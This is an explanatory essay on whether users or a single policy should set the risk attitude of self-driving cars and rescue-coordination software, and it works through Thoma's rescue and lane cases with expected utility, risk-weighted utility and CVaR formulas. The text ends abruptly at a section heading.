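# Who should set the risk attitude of self-driving cars and rescue-coordination systems: each user or one policy for everyone

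## The design question and two example cases

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. A rescue-coordination system is software that decides which emergency a rescue team goes to, in place of a human dispatcher. Both choose between options with uncertain results, and the option with the best average result sometimes carries a higher chance of something terrible. An agent's risk attitude is how it weighs a better average result against a wider spread of possible results, given the value and probability of each result.

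Some dispatchers would choose a sure rescue, while others would give it up for a chance to save more people, and few onlookers would call either group wicked or foolish. Software that takes over the dispatcher's job has to favor one option, so someone must decide which. Each user could decide for their own machine, or a designer or regulator could set one policy for everyone.

The question is already practical for cars. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported in September that Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had brought its driverless taxis to 14 American cities. In California alone, they completed 1,528,823 rides that month, about 51,000 a day, according to state data that Hubbard (2026) reviewed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The rescue centre in the later example was invented by a philosopher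 and is useful because no traffic or passengers complicate the choice.

### Why the machine has a risk attitude at all

A car's sensors show where other road users are now, but to plan even two seconds ahead, its software has to estimate the probabilities of where they will be. In *Technically Speaking Predicting the Future*, the self-driving car developer Motional explains that its software produces several possible paths for each vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian and assigns a probability to each. A model that made a single guess would often average two likely paths, such as straight ahead and left, and predict one that nobody was going to take. The robotaxi company Zoox uses a similar method, with software that looks up to about eight seconds ahead and recalculates every tenth of a second, according to Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*. The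 predictions and their probabilities then go to the planner, the part of the system that compares possible manoeuvres and picks one.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner whose code is public. The planner generates many candidate paths for the car. For each path, it calculates the risk to each road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would do, which is scored from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). It considers paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk only when nothing better is available. For instance, it rules out a risky move to overtake cyclists as long as the car can wait behind them. For each remaining path, the planner adds up penalties for risk, slow progress and discomfort. It chooses the path with the lowest total, then repeats the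 process at the next time step.

The acceptable risk of a collision has to be above zero, because a car that refused every risk would never pull out. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk to accept and how to weigh safety against speed. At present, this is mainly the designer's decision, as Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues noted in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026).

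The weights set how bad a given harm is compared with a given delay, but they don't settle how the planner should compare a small chance of a large harm with a larger chance of a small one. One option is to multiply each harm by its probability and minimise the total. That rule amounts to a risk attitude, as would any other rule that ranked the paths, so the car has a risk attitude even if its engineer never thought about one.

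Human drivers have risk attitudes too, but nobody writes them down beforehand. A driver seconds from a crash has no time to deliberate, and a rescue coordinator may have to choose between two accidents only once in a career. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) observes that the authorities have had limited control over such decisions, because they often have to excuse people who had no time to think and because drivers would not tolerate close supervision by the state. With software, the risk attitude is set before the emergency, so designers have time to reflect on it and regulators can inspect it.

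### Expected value

Planners of this kind compute the expected value of each option, which is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. In Thoma's example, someone chooses between £100 for certain and a 50% chance of £300. The sure option has an expected value of £100, and the gamble has an expected value of 0.5 × £300 + 0.5 × £0 = £150. A single gamble pays either £300 or nothing, and £150 is the average payout someone would approach by taking the gamble many times.

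A risk-neutral agent always picks the option with the highest expected value, however widely the possible outcomes vary. In this example it takes the gamble. Many people would take the £100, and a familiar explanation is that the first hundred pounds may be worth more to them than the second or the third. The sure option may then have the higher expected value when the amounts are valued by their worth to the person, so choosing it doesn't require any special dislike of risk.

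That explanation fails when each further unit of the good counts as much as the last. Lives are the obvious candidate, since the third person saved matters as much as the first. Someone who still accepts a worse average to avoid a bad outcome shows pure risk aversion. The usual way of building machines excludes this attitude. Designers write an objective function, a score for how well each possible outcome meets the machine's goals, and then program or train the machine to maximise the expected score. Thoma objects that this procedure makes the machine risk neutral about the score itself, and that hardly anyone has asked whether it should be.

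### The rescue case and the lane case

Thoma built two cases to show why the question matters. In the rescue case, an automated centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team is certain to save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. All lives count equally, and the options do not differ in any other morally important way. In a harder version, the chance of saving three falls to 34%.

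In the lane case, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway is approaching a pedestrian stumbling at the roadside. A car with two people in it is coming up from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that the pedestrian will trip into its path and die. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance that the other car is moving fast enough for a crash that kills both people in it. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way.

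| Case | Option | Possible results | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Accident 1 | one saved for certain | 1 life saved |
| Rescue | Accident 2 | 50%: three saved; 50%: none | 1.5 lives saved |
| Rescue, harder version | Accident 2 | 34%: three saved; 66%: none | 1.02 lives saved |
| Lane | Stay in lane | 0.3%: one killed; 99.7%: none | 0.003 deaths |
| Lane | Change lanes | 0.1%: two killed; 99.9%: none | 0.002 deaths |

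A risk-neutral machine goes to Accident 2 in both versions of the rescue case and changes lanes in the lane case. Thoma thinks that many people would do the opposite, even with time to reflect, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. She cites no survey data and offers this as an intuition for readers to compare with their own.

The intuition is strongest in the 34% version. The risk-neutral centre abandons someone it could certainly have saved, and will probably save nobody, for an average gain of 0.02 lives. A dispatcher who refused that trade does not seem to be doing anything wrong. But the small margin also limits what the example can prove. The options would tie at a chance of exactly one in three, so going to Accident 1 at 34% gives up almost nothing on average. A person could let certainty decide such a near-tie and still object to giving up an average of half a life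 in the 50% version.

The lane case is less clear-cut than the rescue case, where the cautious option removes all uncertainty. Staying in lane triples the chance that somebody dies, and it counts as cautious only because it rules out the worst result, two deaths. A driver whose overriding wish was not to kill anyone would change lanes, and so would the risk-neutral car. Caution is also not the only possible reason to stay in lane. Steering into another car's path may feel like doing harm, while carrying straight on may feel more like letting it happen. Thoma stipulates that such differences don't apply, but a person answering the question may not manage to set them aside, and then the answer is poor evidence about risk attitude.

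The cases are also simpler than anything a real planner handles, since every probability is exact and only lives are at stake. Thoma chose them for this simplicity. When lives are the only value, any departure from the option with the best average outcome must reflect the attitude to risk.

### Who sets the attitude, and how many cases they have in view

The design question has two parts that can vary separately. The first is who sets the risk attitude, and the second is whether that person or body considers the choice as a single event or as one of the thousands that machines running the same software will meet. Asking only whether to have one setting per user or one policy for the population treats these as one question.

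With a user setting, each owner chooses their own car's risk attitude, or the car learns it from how the owner behaves. One owner's car will stay in its lane and another's will change lanes. Each owner has presumably thought about the lane case as drivers always have, as something that might happen to them once.

A regulator that wants every car to behave alike could adopt a typical-judgement policy, which means describing the lane case to many people as a single event and programming the most common answer into all the cars. The best-known exercise of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website on which MIT researchers collected people's answers to crash dilemmas from 2016 to 2020. In a shorter essay on the same theme, Thoma points out that its scenarios contained no uncertainty, so the answers could not have revealed anyone's risk attitude. She also notes its underlying assumption that a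 designer can keep asking what one car should do, as if only the driver had changed.

A regulator could instead drop that assumption and choose the risk attitude with the best expected results over all the lane cases the cars will ever meet. This aggregate policy favors the risk-neutral choice in Thoma's two cases, because over enough independent repetitions the option with the better average is nearly certain to produce the better total.

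| Approach | Who sets the attitude | How the choice is viewed |
|---|---|---|
| User setting | each user | as a single case |
| Typical-judgement policy | one body, for every machine | as a single case |
| Aggregate policy | one body, for every machine | as one of all the cases the machines will meet |

The typical-judgement policy is hard to classify because it binds every machine, as the aggregate policy does, but treats the choice the way the user setting does. If most people would stay in lane, the typical-judgement policy and the aggregate policy give every car in the country opposite instructions.

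Thoma sorts the approaches by the perspective they take on the choice. She calls a machine a moral proxy when it decides on behalf of some person or body. She distinguishes proxies for "low-level agents", such as users or the human drivers and dispatchers whom machines replace, from proxies for "high-level agents", such as designers and regulators. User settings and crowd-sourced judgements both fall on the low-level side. She adds that adopting users' perspective does not require giving them control, since a designer might do everything possible to copy their considered attitudes and still give them no say over the result. Sorting by control produces a different grouping. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, contrast AI systems that copy their users' risk attitudes with systems whose attitudes the developer sets or tightly constrains. Their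 distinction places a typical-judgement policy with the aggregate policy.

Arguments about one of these matters therefore do not apply to the other. If cars are safer when they all behave predictably, that is a reason for a single policy, but it does not help us choose between the two kinds. Even if a person's judgement about a single case deserves respect, perhaps someone else should write it into the software.

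A user could also choose a setting by imagining thousands of lane cases. Thoma accepts that this makes sense for risks a person takes very often. But each owner controls only one car and will rarely face a fatal dilemma on the road, so the outcomes will probably never average out for them.

### Driver assistance and driverless service

A user setting makes more sense in some cars than in others, depending on the user's role in driving. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, sorts automation into numbered levels. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance, and NHTSA holds the driver fully responsible for driving, even while the system both steers and controls the speed. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At higher levels, the occupant is a passenger with no driving to do.

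British law draws a similar line between assistance and self-driving, and legal responsibility depends on it. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), a driver who uses assistance must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. Once the government has authorised a feature as self-driving, a registered organisation becomes responsible for how the car drives. Some of these features still need a "user-in-charge", who must stay awake in the driving seat, ready to take over, but has immunity from prosecution for how the car drives until then. Others need no user-in-charge, so the car can travel empty or with only passengers, under a licensed operator's oversight.

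London has an arrangement in between. *Uber and Wayve win licences for supervised robotaxis in London* (The Business Times) reports that Wayve's self-driving cars received private hire licences in August 2026 for a service on Uber's app, with a supervisor on every ride who touches the wheel only to intervene. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that a private hire licence legally requires a human, and that the separate permit for driverless services was still unused in September. The customer is already a passenger, but the supervisor can overrule the software.

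A driver who uses assistance can override the car and is responsible for what it does, so the driver is the obvious person to consult about its risk attitude. A robotaxi passenger hires the car for perhaps ten minutes and is not responsible for its driving, and the next passenger may feel differently about risk. Hubbard found that nearly half the miles Waymo's cars now drive in California are empty, and an empty car can still meet a stumbling pedestrian. Even a company that let every customer choose would therefore need to set a risk attitude for its empty cars.

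## What a risk attitude is and how it is written into a machine

A company that wants its empty cars to be cautious has to express caution as a formula, because a planner ranks manoeuvres by comparing numbers. Philosophers, economists and engineers have proposed several such formulas, and two of them can lead to the same decision in the rescue case but different decisions in the lane case.

### Other reasons for a cautious choice

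Someone can make a cautious choice without being averse to risk itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between two cups and none. One cannot tolerate more than one cup, so a second is worth nothing to them and the coin flip offers only a 50% chance of the cup they want. The other enjoys the second cup as much as the first but would give up a guaranteed cup only for a chance at a very valuable prize.

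Only the second drinker shows pure risk aversion. For the first, coffee has diminishing value, meaning each extra cup is worth less than the one before. A machine that orders coffee for the first drinker needs only the correct value of each cup, while a machine that orders for the second also needs the drinker's risk attitude. Thoma's cases exclude diminishing value by treating every life as equally important.

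Some people dislike betting on unknown probabilities, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion. In Daniel Ellsberg's well-known example, a third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A correct bet on the color of a drawn ball wins $100. People commonly prefer betting on red to betting on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely than red. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but in each case people choose the bet whose odds they know.

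A car's software only estimates probabilities, so this kind of caution also matters on the road. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) describes a "distributionally robust" driving controller, which guards against a range of probability estimates in case its best estimate is wrong. A person could want that protection and still be risk neutral when the odds are known. In the rescue and lane cases the odds are known exactly, so ambiguity aversion gives no reason for caution there.

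Partiality means counting harm to some people more heavily than the same harm to others. A car that counted its passenger's death as ten times worse than a pedestrian's would be partial, but it would still be risk neutral if it minimised the expected total of those weighted harms. The "ethical knob", a proposed control that would let owners choose how far a car favours its passengers, changes the car's partiality but not its risk attitude. Partiality towards the passenger cannot affect the choice in the lane case, because the passenger is safe either way.

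Aversion to spread can take several forms. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* distinguishes two groups of people. The first cares more about avoiding the worst results than about gaining the best, and the second thinks very improbable results should not count at all. The second group would be indifferent between the two lanes, because the chances of a death, 0.3% and 0.1%, are both too small to count. Most formulas for risk aversion, including those below, describe the first group.

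### Why the standard design is risk neutral

In their AI textbook, which Thoma cites for the standard approach, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that a rational agent should choose the action "expected to maximize its performance measure". A machine that follows this rule treats a 50% chance of 20 points as equal to a certain 10 points, whatever mix of safety, speed and comfort the points represent.

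Economists and philosophers usually call the quantity an agent should maximise utility, but they disagree about what it is. On the substantive reading, utility measures how valuable an outcome is or how fully it achieves the agent's goals. If three lives are worth three times as much as one, their utility must be three times as high, and an agent that maximises expected utility cannot be purely risk averse. Thoma finds this reading in both AI design and moral philosophy.

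On the formal reading, popular among economists, utility is whatever set of numbers represents a person's preferences, provided those preferences are consistent in certain ways. Someone might value all lives equally and still prefer saving one person for certain to a 50% chance of saving three. Saving three people would then have less than twice the utility of saving one. This difference would reflect the person's caution without implying that the third life was worth less.

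On the formal reading, therefore, a machine can maximise expected utility and still be purely risk averse. Ordinary machines average the score as it stands, so they are not risk averse in this sense. To add this kind of caution, the designer has to apply a curve to the score before averaging it.

Engineers also have a practical reason to prefer plain averages. Wongpiromsarn (2026) notes in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* that designers often use expected costs because they make the computation manageable. The expected cost of a journey is the sum of the expected costs of its parts, so a planner can work out a long path piece by piece. Most other measures of risk don't add up like this. Designers may therefore have made some existing machines risk-neutral to simplify the computation, rather than because of any view about how much risk is acceptable.

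### Three formulas for caution

**A curved scale.** The formula for expected utility is the one for expected value, with the utility of each result in place of the result itself:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible results, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities, and u is the scale. If u is a straight line, the agent is risk neutral about x. A designer makes the agent cautious by curving u so that each further life saved adds less utility than the last, or each further death subtracts more. For example, if the badness of n deaths is n^b, then b = 1 makes the agent risk neutral, and b = 2 makes two deaths four times as bad as one.

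A utility curve that gives reasonable results for small stakes can give absurd ones for large stakes. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if someone maximises expected utility and would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 however rich they were, they must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum at all. Many people might refuse the first bet, but hardly anyone would refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining a billion dollars.

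Some common preferences do not fit any utility curve. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million. Most people choose the $5 million bet. He also offered $1 million for certain against a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the certain million. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that 0.10 × u($5 million) is greater than 0.11 × u($1 million), and the second implies the opposite.

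**Risk-weighted expected utility.** The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that expected utility theory leaves out part of what it takes to pursue one's goals rationally. In her view, people have to decide how much weight to give to what happens in the worse cases and in the better ones, as well as how valuable and how likely each result is. Her formula starts with the worst result, which the agent is sure to do at least as well as, and then adds each possible improvement:

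REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(Pₙ)(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁))

The results run from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ), and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk function r turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. It never falls as the probability rises, and it satisfies r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r curves upwards, as p² does, improvements that come only in the luckier cases get less weight than their probability.

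*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* works through a coin flip that pays 200 or loses 100. Its expected value is 50. With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25, so the agent refuses the bet. The same function allows both common choices in Allais's example, as long as $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million. It also distinguishes the two coffee drinkers, because it represents caution separately from the diminishing value in u.

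The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to theories of this type. People who follow these theories may turn down free information, and they may make a plan and then prefer to abandon it halfway through, even though nothing unexpected has happened. The second problem could matter for a car that recalculates its path many times a second. The planner might begin a manoeuvre because of the step it had planned next, then rank that step differently when the time came.

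**Conditional value at risk.** Engineers more often use conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average over the worst fraction t of outcomes:

CVaR(t) = (1/t) × ∫₀ᵗ Q(q) dq

Q(q) is the value that separates the worst fraction q of outcomes from the rest. At t = 10%, the planner averages only the worst 10% of outcomes. At t = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as t approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible result. Engineers label the fraction inconsistently, so a "level" of 0.9 in one paper can mean the same thing as a "tail" of 0.1 in another.

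CVaR is also a special case of Buchak's formula, with a straight scale and a risk function that stays at zero until p reaches 1 − t and then rises in a straight line to 1. It therefore gives no weight to an improvement that comes only in the best 1 − t of cases, however large, whereas the weighting p^k gives some weight to every possible improvement.

### Risk measures in current motion planners

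Many planners still rank paths by a weighted sum, as Geisslinger and colleagues' planner does. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) tests whether CVaR gives a better forecast of how much room a path will leave between the car and everyone else. It uses 300 recorded drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and compares the forecasts with the clearance the chosen path would actually have left.

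Chang and Ahmed used half of the drives to calculate how much to subtract from a forecast clearance so that the actual clearance would be at least as large as the reduced figure at least 90% of the time. They had to subtract 1.43 metres when the forecast relied on a single predicted future, but only 0.03 metres when it averaged the worst 30% or the worst 10% of predicted futures. The share of paths for which they could promise no overlap with another road user rose from 68.7% to 87.3%. This share was the same for both tail fractions, so the choice between them barely mattered here. Chang and Ahmed were using CVaR to correct optimistic forecasts, not to express anyone's attitude to risk.

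Other planners use CVaR to choose the path. *RCSP* (2026) describes a robot that maximises its average progress minus a multiple of the CVaR of its risk, so its designer has to set the multiple and the tail fraction. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses CVaR as a limit instead. Its controller can allow some risk, at a penalty and up to a cap, because zero risk may be impossible at some moments. The cap and the penalty are also part of the risk attitude.

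Such a setting can be coarse. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for self-driving cars that generates ten possible futures and penalises unsafe distances in the worst 10% of them, which is a single future at each moment it checks. However cautious its formula is, the planner cannot respond to a danger that is missing from all ten. If the futures reflect the true probabilities, a 0.3% chance that a pedestrian stumbles into the road will appear in only about 3% of such sets, and a 0.1% chance in about 1%. To have an even chance of including the rarer event at least once, the planner would need nearly 700 futures.

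These planners also apply CVaR to distances or near misses rather than to deaths. A car may pass within a metre of someone in one in ten predicted futures, while a death might occur in one in a million. A tail fraction of 10% can therefore make a car noticeably more careful about its distance without changing its choice between two very small chances of death.

Wongpiromsarn gives an example similar to the lane case. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement. There is a 0.1% chance that one of them will stumble into the road whatever the car does. Slowing gently adds a 0.9% chance that somebody will take it as an invitation to cross. But it would also reduce the severity of a collision, measured as the squared speed of impact, from 225 to 175.

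The expected harm is lower if the car keeps its speed (0.225) than if it slows (1.75), but the worst case is better if it slows. Under CVaR, slowing is better only when the tail fraction is below about 0.13%. Stopping hard or moving a metre sideways would remove the collision risk but would break lower-ranked rules about comfort, traffic flow or staying in lane. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no manoeuvre is best under every risk measure.

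### The two cases worked through

In the rescue case, going to Accident 2 saves nobody at worst and has a 50% chance of saving three people. With r(p) = p^k, it is worth 3 × 0.5^k. Once k exceeds about 1.58, this falls below 1, the value of the sure rescue, and the system goes to Accident 1. In the 34% version, Accident 2 is worth 3 × 0.34^k, and the system switches to Accident 1 once k exceeds about 1.02. With the squared function from the coin-flip example (k = 2), the system goes to Accident 1 in both versions.

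In the lane case, the results are losses. Staying in lane is worth −1 + 0.997^k, because the worst result is one death and there is a 99.7% chance of avoiding it. Changing lanes is worth −2 + 2 × 0.999^k. At k = 2, these values are about −0.0060 and −0.0040, so the car changes lanes. Changing lanes remains the better option until k reaches about 482.

The threshold is so high because p^k is almost a straight line when p is close to 1. For moderate k, 0.997^k is roughly 1 − 0.003k and 0.999^k is roughly 1 − 0.001k, so the losses from the two options are about 0.003k and 0.002k. Raising k increases both losses in the same proportion, which leaves their ranking unchanged. k has to be in the hundreds before the approximation is inaccurate enough for the possibility of a second death to matter more than the extra chance of a first one.

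A setting of 482 would make both choices cautious, but it would be useless for rescue work. The system would choose saving one person for certain over a 99% chance of saving 100, because 100 × 0.99^482 is about 0.79, which is less than 1.

CVaR leads to much the same difficulty. In the rescue case, nobody is saved in the worst half of the outcomes at Accident 2. The average number saved over the worst fraction t of outcomes is therefore zero if t is 50% or less, and 3(t − 0.5)/t if t is larger. This average is below 1 whenever t is below 75%. In the 34% version, it is below 1 whenever t is below 99%.

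In the lane case, a tail of 10% contains every outcome in which somebody dies, along with many in which nobody does. The tail averages 0.03 deaths for staying and 0.02 for changing lanes, so changing lanes ranks better, as it does under risk neutrality. Once the tail size t is below 0.3%, every outcome in the tail for staying has one death, so its average stays at 1. The tail for changing lanes still averages 0.002/t deaths, which exceeds 1 when t is below 0.2%, and the car then stays in lane. A rescue system with the same setting would choose saving one person for certain over a 99% chance of saving a thousand, because the worst 0.2% of outcomes for the riskier option would all be failures.

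A curved scale can easily change the decision in the lane case. If the badness of n deaths is n^b, the expected badness is 0.003 for staying and 0.001 × 2^b for changing lanes. The car stays in lane once 2^b exceeds 3, which happens when b is above about 1.58. This matches the figure in the rescue case only because both calculations solve 2^b = 3. Above that threshold, the scale rates a crash that kills two people as worse than three separate crashes that kill one person each.

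This scale raises a new problem in the rescue case, because the system's choice can depend on whether the designer counts deaths or lives saved. With the risk function and CVaR, this makes no difference. Suppose there are four victims. Going to Accident 1 leaves three people dead for certain, while going to Accident 2 leaves either one or four dead. If the designer counts deaths, the system chooses the sure rescue once b exceeds about 2.26, or about 1.05 in the 34% version. If the designer instead counts lives saved and gives n of them a utility of n^a, the system chooses the sure rescue in the original version when a falls below about 0.63. Including other deaths that day in the count would change the threshold again.

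A value of b above 2.26 therefore makes both machines cautious, but it also makes them choose 13 certain deaths over a 1% chance of 100 deaths, even though that chance averages only one death. On the substantive reading of utility, this scale also contradicts the stipulation that all lives count equally. The formal reading removes the contradiction, but the machines would still choose the 13 deaths.

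A different risk function, r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^c, gives both common judgements at a moderate setting. Here c = 1 is risk neutral and smaller values are more cautious. With c = 0.5, the weight on a bad result is the square root of its probability. Staying in lane has a weighted harm of √0.003, or about 0.055, and changing lanes has one of 2 × √0.001, or about 0.063, so the car stays. In Accident 2, the risky rescue is worth 3 × (1 − √0.5), or about 0.88, so the rescue system takes the sure rescue. It would also sensibly take a 99% chance of saving 100 people over one certain rescue.

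| Formula | Rescue, 50% chance: cautious when | Rescue, 34% chance: cautious when | Lane case: cautious when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badness of n deaths is n^b (four rescue victims) | b above 2.26 | b above 1.05 | b above 1.58 |
| Risk function p^k | k above 1.58 | k above 1.02 | k above about 482 |
| CVaR over the worst fraction t | t below 75% | t below 99% | t below 0.2% |
| Risk function 1 − (1 − p)^c | c below 0.58 | c below 0.98 | c below 0.63 |

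The last function has its own drawback, which is that it gives tiny probabilities much more weight than their size. With c = 0.5, a one-in-a-million chance of a death gets a weight of one in a thousand, a thousand times its probability. A car takes tiny risks like this whenever it pulls out of a side road, while waiting causes a nearly certain delay. If its designer weighed the risk directly against the delay, the car might hardly move. The function could therefore make a car drive badly even though it gives the expected answer in two invented cases.

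A single number is therefore not enough to describe a risk attitude. Suppose an owner who would choose both the sure rescue and the current lane asks for a "cautious" machine, and the manufacturer sets k to 2 or t to 10%. The rescue system will do what the owner wants, but the car will change lanes, which the owner does not want. Measuring the owner's attitude more precisely, for example with a series of choices between bets, would not help if the manufacturer summarised the answers with the wrong formula. Whoever sets the risk attitude, whether an owner, a company or a regulator, has to choose a formula as well as the number that goes into it.

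## On whose behalf the machine chooses, and who bears the risk

A formula for how cautious a machine should be has to use somebody's attitude to risk. The rescue centre's software could choose as a human dispatcher would, or as a regulator responsible for every rescue centre would. In the lane case, the people with the most at stake are a pedestrian and two strangers in another car, and nobody has asked them how much risk they accept.

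### Framing a choice and answering for it

Thoma calls the choice between these low-level and high-level agents the moral proxy problem. She cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that we must know who the moral agent is before we apply any moral theory to crash optimisation. Crash optimisation means choosing the manoeuvre that best limits or distributes harm when a collision is possible or unavoidable.

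Deciding on whose behalf the machine chooses can settle two questions. One is whether the designer should analyse one driver's choice on one road or the combined effect of many such choices. The other is who answers for the result, by paying compensation, accepting blame or overseeing the machine afterwards. The person whose choice is analysed may not be the one who is responsible. For example, a manufacturer that copies its customers' attitudes without giving them control analyses the decision from the customer's position but keeps most of the responsibility.

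*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* draws on Nyholm's work to discuss two 2016 crashes, which show how much responsibility can depend on supervision. In one, a Tesla Model S that was driving itself hit a truck its sensors had missed. If the person in the car had instructions to supervise and be ready to take over, it could make sense to hold that person accountable. In the other, a Google car hit a bus that it had predicted would give way. Google, which monitored and updated the car's driving, accepted some of the responsibility. Deciding who was responsible for these crashes does not settle how cautious the software should have been.

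Thoma nevertheless thinks it can be unfair to blame one party for a choice the machine made from another party's point of view. Suppose a car takes a gamble that makes sense only as one of thousands, and it saves nobody when it could have saved someone for certain. Its owner could fairly object to being blamed for a choice they would never have endorsed. A designer who copied the owners' caution could just as fairly object to being blamed for the extra deaths across all the cars. Thoma concludes that anyone who will be held responsible for a choice has some claim to have it framed from their own point of view. When these points of view lead to different instructions, not all of the claims can be met. Sharing responsibility between designers and users doesn't help, because they must agree on which decision they are negotiating about before they can reach a compromise.

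This argument is stronger for blame than for money. An insurer pays for crashes it had no part in, but few people would say that it should therefore choose the manoeuvre. The individual owner may not be the right person to blame either. Thoma reports Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin's argument that whether a car ever meets a stumbling pedestrian is partly luck, so it seems unfair to hold one unlucky owner responsible and not the others who used the same kind of car in the same way. They would spread the responsibility over all users, and Thoma adds that placing it on the manufacturer would also avoid the unfairness. But owners are closer to the harm than designers are, because they decide to use the machine and may watch the crash happen, and they may feel responsible whatever the law says.

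### Representatives and tools

Thoma uses "proxy" for a machine that acts for anyone, including a regulator. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán use it more narrowly in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. Their proxy agents copy a user's risk attitude because they represent that user. The developer sets the risk attitude of off-the-shelf tools, which people use to get good results. Lawyers and personal assistants represent their clients, since others treat their words and actions as the client's, while doctors and travel agents work for clients without speaking for them. An assistant that sends emails in its user's name misrepresents that user if it is much bolder than they are.

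By this test, a self-driving car is closer to a tool, because other drivers don't read a robotaxi's lane change as a message from its passenger. A dispatch system might represent the rescue service, but it would hardly represent the dispatcher it replaced.

A car treated as a tool need not be risk neutral. Its developer could make it cautious or let owners choose a risk setting, much as pension providers offer conservative, moderate and aggressive funds. But an owner who picks an aggressive setting also risks other people's lives, unlike a saver who risks their own money in an aggressive fund. Even for proxy agents, Clatterbuck and her co-authors think it would be unacceptable to match a car to an owner who likes to drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit or cut across lanes of traffic.

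### Three rules for choosing for someone else

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma asks how to choose for another person when reasonable people differ about risk. She imagines a patient who values each remaining year of life equally. One treatment is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise has no effect on its length. The second treatment has a smaller average loss, 1.8 years, but either choice seems reasonable.

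A relative or doctor who has to decide for a patient could follow one of three rules. Under a permissive rule, they may act on any reasonable risk attitude, including their own. Under a required rule, they must act on one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality or strong caution, whatever they or the patient would prefer. Under a deferential rule, they adopt the patient's attitude, or their best guess at it.

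How people choose for others gives little guidance. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu, which found that the choices people make for others are "relatively unrelated" to their predictions of what those others would choose. People also don't consistently choose more cautiously for others than for themselves.

The case for deferring to a person's caution depends on why they are cautious. Suppose a relative chooses a gamble for a cautious patient, and the patient loses no years of life. If the patient was cautious only as a strategy for living longer, they got everything they wanted. If they also cared about not having to face the gamble, they lost something despite the good outcome. Deference is plausible in the second case, but Thoma doubts the argument for it in the first, because a cautious person may be content to have someone bolder act for them.

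All of these rules start with a single patient whose own interests are at stake. But in the lane case, the car's passenger is safe either way, and the risk falls on third parties who did not choose to use the machine. A planner that deferred to the passenger would therefore be deferring to someone who bears none of the risk.

Deferring to the third parties instead can go badly wrong when their attitudes differ. Suppose a coin toss will affect how many more years two people live. Under plan A, a cautious person gets 10 years for certain, while a daring person gets 18 on heads and none on tails. Under plan B, the cautious person gets 22 years on heads and 1 on tails, while the daring person gets 11 for certain. Both may well prefer plan A. Yet if it doesn't matter who gets which life, plan B is better however the coin lands. On heads it gives 22 and 11 years rather than 18 and 10, and on tails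 it gives 11 and 1 rather than 10 and 0. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites proofs by Simon Blessenohl and others that respecting everyone's risk attitude can conflict in this way with choosing what is sure to turn out better.

In the lane case, deferring to the risk attitudes of the people affected gives no answer. The pedestrian wants the car to change lanes and the people in the other car want it to stay in its lane, however cautious or daring they are. They disagree because of where they are, so knowing their risk attitudes would not help the car decide. A permissive rule would let the designer or owner choose by their own attitude, but a stranger at risk can ask why that person's attitude should count. A required attitude can at least apply to everyone, provided someone can say which attitude to require.

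### Buchak's cautious default

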